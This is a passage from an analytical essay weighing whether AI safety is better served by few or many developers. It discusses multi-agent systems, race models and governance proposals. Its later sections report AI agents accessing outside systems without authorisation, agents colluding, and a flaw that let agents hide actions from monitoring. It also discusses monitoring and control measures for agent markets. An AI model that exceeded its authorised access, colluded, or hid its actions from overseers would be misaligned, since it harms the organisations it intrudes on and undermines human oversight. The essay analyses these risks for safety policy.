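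None of these systems needs broad goals. A translation system might draw on history, chemistry and psychology, but its task ends when it has produced the text. Drexler relies on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If so, a highly intelligent system can have a small, short-lived goal that gives it no reason to acquire resources or protect itself. The systems needn't share a goal either. There is no standard way to add up their goals, and some of the systems would compete. A client could ask one system for a plan and a rival system for criticism of it.

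Drexler concedes that people could combine services into a single agent with broad goals, and that one might emerge without anyone intending it. His argument therefore shows only that general capability can exist without such an agent.

Drexler's forecast of specialisation has been less accurate. He expected developers to remove abilities that a task didn't need, because they cost money, so an efficient translation system would be unable to plan a vehicle's path. A single language model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions. He acknowledged in 2023 that a single general technology could provide many distinct services, although developers still adapt it to particular tasks.

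A single firm could also develop all of Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services. He thinks development works best when a central service pools data from many copies of a system in use, as when a maker of self-driving cars learns from millions of miles of driving a day. The company with the most cars on the road would then have the most data.

### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) develops the idea for AI agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. The paper uses "patchwork AGI" to mean general capability that arises from many interacting agents, none of which has it alone.

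They give the example of a financial report. Agent A receives the request and sends Agent B to find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings. Agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and Agent A writes up the results. The group can produce a report that none of its members could produce alone.

In a larger network, agents would need to find and understand one another. Tomašev and colleagues point to shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced to connect AI systems to data sources. If connecting agents becomes easy, the network could grow quickly. A better orchestrator, the program that assigns tasks, could also suddenly let the existing agents do more together. People might not notice, because tests of each model would give the same results as before. The researchers suggest watching for groups of agents that,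 across many fields, routinely solve tasks no single member could.

The hypothesis is based on the uneven abilities of single models. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. By May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a person 16 hours or more. A single model can now do much of the work that seemed to need a patchwork of agents a year earlier.

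Their economic argument depends less on the limits of single models and starts from scarcity. A frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper models that are good enough. If a company's requests were all the same size and it sent 90% of them to a model at a tenth of the price, its bill would fall by 81%. Such savings create demand for specialised models and for routers, programs that choose a model for each request. The heavy use of cheap open-weight models on Vercel's platform fits the argument. But leading companies sell smaller models too, so scarcity is a better reason to expect many models than to expect many developers.

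The other half of the argument, about dispersed knowledge, goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". Hayek argued that nobody holds all the knowledge needed to run an economy. People know their own circumstances, such as a half-empty ship or an idle machine, and a central planner can't gather all of this in time. Prices let people respond to changes they don't know about. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Tomašev and colleagues similarly expect a market of agents to discover and serve needs more efficiently than any centralised model.

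Software weakens part of Hayek's argument, because an AI company can collect data from millions of copies of its model at once, as Drexler recommends. Other knowledge stays local, because a hospital may refuse to share its records and an experienced manager may be unable to put what she knows into words. But the hospital can run somebody else's general model on its own records. Dispersed knowledge is therefore a good reason to let many people deploy and direct AI, but it gives little reason to expect many companies to train it.

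### Why a diverse team might discover more

Singer and Garzino Demo, two philosophers at the University of Pennsylvania, defend teams on different grounds in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026). They argue that deep scientific breakthroughs will come from groups of AI agents that think differently from one another, as they usually have from groups of people. Such groups search more widely and are slower to settle on a wrong answer. They can also combine cautious members with speculative ones, whereas one researcher finds it hard to be both.

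The argument for wider search uses a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. In their model, each problem-solver improves a solution step by step until its own method finds nothing better. The group gets stuck only where every member gets stuck. Suppose a problem has 100 dead ends and each of three solvers gets stuck at 30 of them. Working together doesn't help if those are the same 30 for each solver, but if their weaknesses are unrelated, only about three dead ends will stop the whole group.

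The theorem applies to difficult problems, and it assumes that everyone agrees which of two solutions is better. Researchers often can't agree on that, and Singer and Garzino Demo's example, the cause of stomach ulcers, shows why. Most researchers blamed excess acid, and an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. A few kept looking, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published evidence that bacteria were the cause. They were right. The case supports continuing to pursue minority views, but people remember it because the minority was right, and communities also spend money on minority views that turn out to be wrong.

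Singer and Garzino Demo say a developer can make AI agents differ by adding randomness to their answers, giving them different instructions, or building them from different data and designs. They don't count the "experts" inside models such as Kimi K3, because a developer trains these together for a single objective. They also warn that a model asked to criticise its own answer will usually still have the gap that caused the mistake. Yet they think instructions alone can bring some of the benefits of diversity, for example by having one agent reason as an economist and another as a political theorist. Both points can be right, since instructions change which knowledge a model uses but don't supply knowledge it lacks.

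They also expect coordination to cost AI agents little, because software has no personal tensions. Experiments have found that the costs can be large.

### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

A team that beats a single agent may simply have used more compute. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to rule this out by giving both the same tools, the same instructions and the same maximum number of reasoning rounds in total. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in five arrangements:

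- Single: one agent does everything.

- Independent: several agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without checking them.

- Centralised: a lead agent divides the work and combines the results.

- Decentralised: the agents debate as equals.

- Hybrid: a lead agent directs the others, who can also exchange some messages directly.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative to single agent | Worst team, relative to single agent |
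|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

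Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all the tasks and team designs. The range matters more than this average, which depends on which tasks were chosen.

Financial analysis divides naturally among agents because one can read the news while a second searches company filings and a third looks at operations. Planning in Minecraft is harder to divide. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team used its budget on messages about this three-step task, with one agent given the recipe, another checking an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third doing the crafting.

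Kim and colleagues conclude that teams start to perform worse than a single agent once that agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is little left to gain and coordination still adds overhead. If so, better models will make teams less useful on today's tasks, though people may then use teams for harder ones. The exact threshold is uncertain because it is the ratio of two estimates, one of which, the effect of adding agents, is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A decentralised team also did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent succeeded well over 45% of the time.

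The budgets weren't perfectly equal either. Kim and colleagues matched reasoning rounds, but they calculate that the teams' overhead was 1.6 to 6.2 times a single agent's token budget. Extra compute may therefore explain part of the gain in finance, and it makes the losses elsewhere look worse.

In the study, independent teams "amplified" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures created, not of how often tasks failed. The rate of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

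*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with teams of agents under a fixed limit on thinking tokens. The questions required several facts, such as which river runs through the city where a certain composer was born. Across two question sets, three model families and five team designs, the single agent did as well as the team or better. Teams did better only when the single agent became bad enough at using the material it was given.

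*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) summarises a mathematical reason for this. If one agent passes another a summary of a document, the second can't recover what the summary left out. A single agent that reads the whole document has at least as much information as the second. But the proof assumes that an agent's accuracy doesn't fall as it has more to read. If accuracy does fall, dividing the work can help.

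Very long tasks favour teams of agents the most. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* discusses a proof by other researchers that a team's relative advantage grows with the number of steps. One group completed a million-step task without a mistake by splitting it into single steps. An agent that got 99.9999% of steps right would complete such a task without a mistake only 37% of the time.

These results fit the wider pattern that *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes. Teams tend to help when agents can work on separate parts at once, and to hurt when each step depends on the last. Larger teams aren't always more efficient. On software development tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents used the fewest tokens each in teams of around eight, although this figure doesn't measure the quality of the software.

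On balance, the experiments count against the claim that a population of agents is generally more capable than one agent. They provide less evidence about the diversity that Singer and Garzino Demo want. Kim and colleagues' 260 configurations paired each model with each arrangement, so they tested the division of labour among copies of a single model. A fair test of diversity would compare those copies with an equally expensive team of models trained by different developers on different data.

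### Ten roles, one model

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses ten agents, all running on one company's model, to catch dangerous combinations of medicines. One reads the patient's history, one searches the medical literature, one reasons as a chemist, another as a kidney specialist, and so on. The pharmacist gets a warning if any of them flags a problem.

Suppose ten agents run on the same model, and each alone would miss 5% of dangerous combinations. If their misses were unrelated, all ten would miss the same combination about once in ten trillion cases. But if a fifth of each agent's misses came from a gap in the model's training data, all ten would share those misses, and the team would miss 1% of dangerous combinations. Adding ten more agents with different roles would not lower that rate, because they would have the same gap.

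*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* writes this floor as ρε, where ε is the chance of failure and ρ is, in effect, the share of failures common to every copy. Here it is 0.2 × 5%, or 1%. Replacing five of the agents with copies of a second model whose gap is equally large but unrelated would cut the 100 misses to about one. But if the second model's developer had distilled it from the first, it might have inherited the same gap.

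The extra roles also produce more false warnings. If each of ten agents independently flags 2% of safe combinations by mistake, about 18% of safe combinations will trigger a warning. A busy pharmacist might start to ignore the warnings.

Giving one model ten roles doesn't spread control either. If the model is closed, its owner can change all ten agents with one update, raise the price or cut off access. An open-weight model would protect the agents from this, but they would all still have the same gap. Using models from several developers would address both problems, though connecting them would take more work.

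Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in using copies of one model, which can communicate quickly and are less likely to work at cross purposes. A company that wants its agents to coordinate smoothly therefore has a reason to choose copies, even if a research group looking for unusual ideas would do better with different models. If most buyers want coordination, a world with millions of agents could still depend on three or four developers.

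### When the group fails but no member does

A population of agents can also behave badly even when each one does what its owner asked. In a 2025 report, "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI", Lewis Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure. Agents that want the same thing may fail to coordinate, as when two drivers swerve in the same direction to avoid each other. Agents with different goals may get into conflicts that leave everyone worse off. Agents may also collude, cooperating when other people need them to compete or check one another.

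Agents can collude without agreeing to. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level just by watching the market, without communicating. An inspector who examined one seller's program might find only an instruction to earn as much as possible. Copies of one company's model can also cooperate in ways nobody wants, as OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

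Drexler observes that a fixed program, which always treats the same input in the same way, can't negotiate or adapt to another program's purpose. This protects against collusion when the program is something like a translation service. But the agents in a patchwork have to exchange messages, remember which partners are reliable and adjust their plans. These abilities make the group more capable but also make collusion easier.

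Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that agents trade in a controlled market with limited, monitored connections to the outside world. They suggest four layers of protection, so that one may work when another fails:

- Market rules. Every agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner. Before accepting a high-stakes task, it would put down a deposit, which it would lose if it acted maliciously or negligently. Small fees would discourage floods of messages, and automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity spiked.

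- Minimum standards for each agent, including resistance to malicious instructions and a reliable way for authorised people to stop it.

- Monitoring by independent overseers, who would look for groups that suddenly became better at solving problems while also gathering resources.

- Outside law, including liability, compulsory insurance and limits on how much compute or power a group of agents could accumulate.

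Safety checks cost money, so careless agents could undercut careful ones. The researchers suggest certificates that would let safer agents charge more, but they admit that the risks of complex tasks are hard to price in advance.

They argue that such a market might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can record what passes between agents more easily than they can interpret what happens inside a model. This is plausible for agents that collude through messages, but recording messages wouldn't catch the pricing algorithms, which exchanged none.

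The market would also need someone at its centre to keep the register of identities, set the fees and decide when to halt trading. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could take over these functions and disable the safeguards or use them as weapons.

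## The safety case for few developers

Even a market of independent agents needs overseers, who can monitor only a limited number of developers. The scaling-first camp would rather have them monitor a few companies. Its members argue that a few developers would feel less pressure to cut corners and could use a lead over competitors to work on safety. They add that a few sites are easier to guard and inspect, that safety researchers need access to the strongest models, and that each extra developer increases the chance that someone builds a disastrous system.

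### Why rivals cut corners

A developer that spends an extra month on testing may lose customers, or the whole race, to a rival that doesn't. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of this pressure, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.

2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).

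3. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.

4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill counts for much more than cutting corners.

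Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Each of the n teams wins 1/n of the time, so the expected loss is ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

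More teams make the race more dangerous because a team with many rivals seldom expects to win, so it seldom expects its own carelessness to matter.

The formulas for all three levels of knowledge give these results when μ = 2 and e = 1:

| What teams know about capability | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
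| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that the teams were always safest when they knew nothing about capabilities. A team has a reason to take risks if it knows it is weak, and a leader has a reason to hurry if it knows a rival is close. This complicates the case for inspection, because inspectors who passed one company's results to another could make the race more dangerous. Confidential inspections would avoid that, but AI companies already publish test scores and can judge fairly well where their rivals stand.

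Fewer teams are safer, with one exception. When capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, adding teams can reduce the danger. At μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. This is because only weak teams gamble in this situation, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

Lower enmity also helps. When the teams know nothing, e and n enter the formula only as a product, so halving the enmity reduces the danger as much as halving the number of teams. With five teams and μ = 2, halving the enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging. Teams that trusted one another could therefore get much of the benefit of having fewer teams without any of them dropping out.

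The model has a single finish line and precautions can only slow a team down, so its percentages aren't forecasts. If careful companies attract better staff or more customers, competition can push towards safety instead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few people have done this.

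Amodei accepts that competition also drives companies to neglect safety. He also acknowledges that leading gives Anthropic more influence but speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a race to the top also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Amodei's only evidence for the size of the race to the top's effect is his own experience of hiring, so it is hard to say how much of the commercial pressure it offsets.

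### Spending a lead on safety

The race model also supports the idea that a leader can be careful and still win. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The average lead is μ/(n + 1), so it halves when the number of teams rises from two to five.

A lead has to last long enough for the work the leader wants to do. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei writes that the leading US companies are usually within a few months of one another and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds 6–12 months. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. If all the US companies merged, the combined developer could wait 6–12 months before a Chinese rival caught up, assuming China didn't speed up in response.

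Whether that is enough depends on how hard alignment is, that is, how hard it is to make AI systems behave as people intend. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks international coordination is likely to be necessary. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and he considers stopping or pausing AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

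If Lifland is right, reducing the number of American developers can't gain enough time, and an agreement with China matters far more. If alignment needs only a few extra months, a comfortable lead could let the leading developer finish the work instead of skipping it. Either way, that developer has to choose to use its lead for safety rather than to get further ahead.

### Guarding the weights and studying the models

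Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Each company that holds frontier weights has its own staff, buildings and security systems, and thieves need to find a weakness in only one company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report which found that stopping well-resourced attackers, such as determined states, may be impossible without government assistance. A government could help three companies more easily than thirty, and could inspect them more thoroughly.

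Good security delays the spread of new capabilities, but older ones have already spread. The best open-weight models are about half a year behind the best closed ones, so guarding a few sites protects roughly the newest half-year of progress. That could still help a lot if defenders use the time to fix the weaknesses that the newest models can exploit.

The argument about research starts from failures that appear only in strong models. A model that can't discover a new software flaw can't use one to escape from a test environment, so researchers who study weaker models may never see that failure. Researchers may also need to examine how a model was trained and what happens inside it, which an ordinary customer can't do.

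But researchers only need access to the strongest models, not ownership. In a 2026 pilot review, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The argument therefore supports letting outsiders into frontier laboratories at least as much as it supports having few laboratories. With only a few, governments would have fewer access agreements to negotiate, but a single refusal would close off much of the frontier.

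### The unilateralist's curse

Having many developers can cause trouble even if all of them are careful and well-meaning. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) considered a group whose members all want what is best for the group, and each of whom can take an action that affects everyone. If each member acts on their own judgement, the group takes the action more often than it should, because only one member has to think it a good idea.

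Suppose that publishing a certain model's weights would do more harm than good, and that each developer able to publish them has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that somebody publishes is 10% with one developer, 41% with five and 65% with ten. The developer that publishes will tend to be the one that most underestimated the harm. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the winner is the bidder who valued the item most and so may have paid too much.

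Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* gives as examples the introduction of rabbits to Australia and the possibility that one country might try to alter the climate by itself. Its remedies are to decide as a group, deliberate with others before acting, or defer to what the other members think. None of these requires fewer developers, since twenty companies that agreed to publish dangerous weights only after a majority vote would be less exposed to the curse than three that each decided alone.

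Group decisions also carry a risk, because most of the group can be wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* quotes Bostrom and his colleagues conceding that the historical record does not clearly support a rule of conformity. The bacterial theory of ulcers, for example, might have taken longer to gain acceptance if its supporters had needed their colleagues' permission to investigate it. But Marshall and Warren could have dropped that theory if it had been mistaken, whereas a developer can't recall published weights. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a good reason to restrict irreversible releases, but a much weaker reason to restrict who does research.

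### One bad draw

Similar arithmetic applies to accidents. Suppose each of n developers has a probability p of producing a disastrous system, and their failures are independent. The chance that all of them avoid disaster is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 5%, the chance of at least one disaster is 14% with three developers and 64% with twenty.

Both assumptions, independence and a fixed p, have a large effect on the answer:

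| Assumption | Three developers | Twenty developers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, p = 5% | 14% | 64% |
| Half of each developer's 5% comes from a flaw that all share | 10% | 42% |
| All of the 5% comes from a shared flaw | 5% | 5% |
| Independent failures, but racing raises p to 10% among twenty | 14% | 88% |
| Independent failures, but p is only 0.75% among twenty | 14% | 14% |

Developers might share flaws because they use the same training methods, copy one another's models or rely on the same test software. The more flaws they share, the less each additional developer adds to the danger. If p changes with n, a larger field could be more or less dangerous. Going by the race model, p would rise as the field grows. But p could fall if the twenty developers built weaker systems or checked one another's work. At 0.75% each, they would together be about as safe as three developers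 at 5% each.

The value of p can differ between developers. If three frontier companies each have a 5% chance of disaster and seventeen smaller ones each have a 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one disaster is about 21%. This mixture looks more like the present industry than twenty equal companies do. But the smaller developers' risk will rise as they reach capabilities that only the frontier companies have now, unless the world has learned by then how to handle such systems.

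Merging companies may not reduce the number of draws either. Each new, more capable model brings another chance of disaster, so three developers that each train four dangerous models make twelve draws, as does a single company that trains all twelve. At 5% a draw, the chance of at least one disaster is 46% in both cases.

Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and he objects to picturing AI development as rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. This is a good reason not to treat 5% as fixed, but one company's careful choices lower only its own p. If even one developer has a high p, the total risk stays high however careful the others are.

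Amodei's other point is a better reply to the formula. He expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously, so one careful developer might protect everyone. In that case, the same arithmetic favours having more developers. If each has a 30% chance of building a system that can contain the others' failures, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66% with three developers and over 99.9% with twenty.

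It makes sense to count the possible protectors rather than the possible failures only if protection arrives before the damage becomes irreversible. The reply is also compatible with having few developers, because one careful leader could provide the protection alone. That protection would fail if the leader turned out to be careless.

### A single Western project

If having fewer developers is safer, having only one might seem safest. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines this idea by comparing several competing Western projects with a single one closely tied to the US government.

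They expect one project to reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside it might still compete, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling Western compute might lengthen the US lead, which would let the project slow down later. But China might pool its own compute in response or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, and bureaucracy might slow the American project. A government that had justified the project as a race against China would also find it politically harder to pause.

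The effect on security is similarly uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences. But it would also attract earlier and more serious attacks, and if it grew larger than the separate projects combined, it would have more staff and buildings to secure. The government could instead require several companies to meet high security standards. Forethought thinks a single project is more likely to keep weights from criminals and small groups than from China, which would be the most capable and most motivated thief.

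Hadshar and Davidson see concentrated power as the main drawback of a single project. Such a project would hold more resources than any of its predecessors, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. Without a competitor, it would have little incentive to sell its best systems widely. They also fear that a small group could use the project to seize power. Legal checks might help, but a government can repeal them more easily than it can create a rival company.

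Forethought concludes that centralising is "probably net bad" but calls this very uncertain. The conclusion depends partly on the two researchers' estimate that misaligned AI has less than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put the risk at 50% could accept their reasoning about power and still prefer a single project if it made the systems much safer.

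They also deny that a single project is inevitable. As training costs rise, the market may support fewer developers, but two can survive if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it. They think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them. One of their compromises is a central project that only trains base models and tests their safety, then shares slightly weaker ones with many companies to adapt and sell. Another keeps several developers but requires each to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model.

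Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise, and asks what would make a government-led project safer if it did. She proposes seven features:

- Fast reporting of dangers. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after every set increase in compute, and whenever a model showed a capability on a list of dangerous ones. Staff could also raise concerns through a protected dissent channel.

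- Pause rules. Both technical staff and leaders could stop work in an emergency, and each new stage would require evidence that it was safe to go on.

- A board of technical experts, with legal power from Congress to block new training runs.

- Internal auditors, and a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks.

- A division that tracks rival countries and plans for crises, including stolen weights and attempts to seize power from inside.

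- A programme to develop ways of verifying international limits on AI.

- Limits on what AI systems may do when they help with AI research.

She bases the emergency reporting partly on a 1959 US government system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, the system cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. A faster message helps only if its recipient is willing to stop the project, so the board's independence matters more than the speed of the channel.

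Congress could require several companies to adopt most of these features, so the list gives little support to centralisation itself. A single project would still need to add them, because merging the laboratories would not by itself create an independent board or give anyone the power to stop training.

### Incidents at the leading laboratories

In 2026, agents from several leading companies accessed outside systems without authorisation. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures by four companies between July and September. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic's had entered the systems of three organisations, Google's those of three companies, and Meta's those of one. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times.

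These four companies are among the world's best-funded AI developers, so having only a few rich developers isn't enough to prevent such failures. The incidents also look related. Agents from different companies crossed boundaries during tests, and configuration mistakes gave models internet access at Meta and in a later case at OpenAI. If companies share a weakness, the formula for independent failures overstates how much safer three developers are than twenty.

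Having few developers to watch also didn't ensure that anyone watched them closely. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems a week before OpenAI attributed it to OpenAI's own agents. Google disclosed its May incidents in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

Size clearly helped Anthropic, which found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. A small company might not have the staff to do that. OpenAI could also stop its own agents because it controlled the computers they ran on. If the agents had run on downloaded weights somewhere else, the developer could not have shut them down.

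It is unclear whether a larger field would have had more incidents. Small developers may have fewer because their models are weaker, or may have some that they never noticed or disclosed. The incidents show that containment can fail at the best-resourced companies, but they provide little evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, because much more would have to go wrong for unauthorised access to lead to a disaster on the scale that either camp fears.

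### Whether the pauses held

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. By late August it had resumed some smaller-scale work but not its largest planned run, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI said that its stricter security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

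Anthropic then paused some of its own reinforcement learning, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety rules.

In late September OpenAI paused training again, this time for all its most capable models. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training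 after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the restart three weeks later, on 23 October. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's repairs to the vulnerabilities found in their own review.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, less than two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The cancellation therefore delayed OpenAI by some weeks but didn't make it fall behind its competitors.

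On 30 November Anthropic announced the six-week delay, which had moved pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from text) from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continued, and Anthropic said it would extend the delay if its security wasn't good enough by January (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026).

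Outsiders can't easily check any of this. The techtrenches.dev blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company launched new models on 9 November as its training plans slipped. The blogger still believes Anthropic delayed something, because its share prospectus of 26 October had mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk.

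By the companies' own accounts, the completed pauses lasted as long as promised, and Anthropic's delay was still under way in early December. But all of them were short and partial, and each company decided when its own would end. They are evidence against the bleakest view of competition, in which no company ever slows down alone. They also fit the race model quite well, since companies whose leads last a few months gave up days or weeks.

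Anthropic's rules for new models show the same pressure. The company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, although Amodei recommends that the law make every company wait 60–90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to competition and to investors' demands for new models. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said that its own pause in September came at a "real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether its rivals were following comparable standards.

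The race model's warning about information applies to what developers know of each other's capabilities, not of each other's precautions. A company that could confirm its rivals had also stopped would lose less by stopping for longer. Confirming this for five companies would be much easier than for fifty, which is probably the strongest practical argument for having few developers. This argument depends on someone having the authority to check, but President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

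## The safety case for many developers

Supporters of decentralised development argue that having many developers would make AI safer. They say more people would find flaws, and defenders would have tools as good as the attackers'. They also expect that AI systems from different teams would be less likely to fail in the same way at the same time, and that no single break-in would be catastrophic. Each of these claims holds better for some dangers than for others.

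### More testers and better-equipped defenders

The open-weights letter that Microsoft and other companies signed in July 2026 makes most of this case. The signatories argue that closed models aren't safe by default, because hackers can break into them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They add that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks. They concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Their main evidence is the record of open-source software, which they say shows that transparency can be more secure than secrecy.

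The comparison with software only partly works. A programmer who finds a mistake in open-source code can correct it and publish the fix, which protects everyone who installs it. Nobody can read a model's weights in that way, so outsiders find flaws by testing, and fixing them usually requires more training. An attacker can also keep using the old version. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* similarly says that community review generally makes ordinary software more secure, but that users of open-weight models can remove the safeguards with minimal effort.

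More testers therefore help people who want a reliable model, such as a hospital that needs to know when its model invents facts, but do little to stop someone who wants a harmful one.

The argument about equal tools is better. A small software firm can run an open model on its own code without showing that code to another company or waiting for permission. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests this flexibility helped Hugging Face work out what was happening when AI agents attacked it in July. But Cato gives no details, and it wrongly names Claude as the attacker when the agents were OpenAI's.

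Having many suppliers also keeps services running. If three companies served equal shares of the market, an attack that shut one down would cut off a third of all users, compared with about 3% if there were thirty companies. Having more suppliers doesn't offer the same protection against theft, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights, and anyone can obtain public weights without stealing them.

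### Four checks with one blind spot

The argument from variety depends on how often different systems make the same mistakes. Suppose four AI systems check a piece of software, and each misses 30% of the faults. If their misses are independent, all four will miss about 0.8% of the faults (0.3⁴).

Now suppose a tenth of each system's misses come from one shared cause, such as a gap in data that all four trained on. Then all four miss 3% of faults for that reason. Each system also misses another 27% of faults for other reasons, and these misses coincide across all four about 0.5% of the time, so about 3.5% of faults get through.

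| Checks | Faults that every check misses |
|---|---|
| One | 30% |
| Four, with independent misses | 0.8% |
| Four, with a tenth of misses from a shared cause | 3.5% |
| Five, with the same shared cause | 3.1% |
| Four, one of which doesn't have the shared cause | 1.5% |

Replacing one of the checks with a truly different one helps far more than adding a fifth of the same kind.

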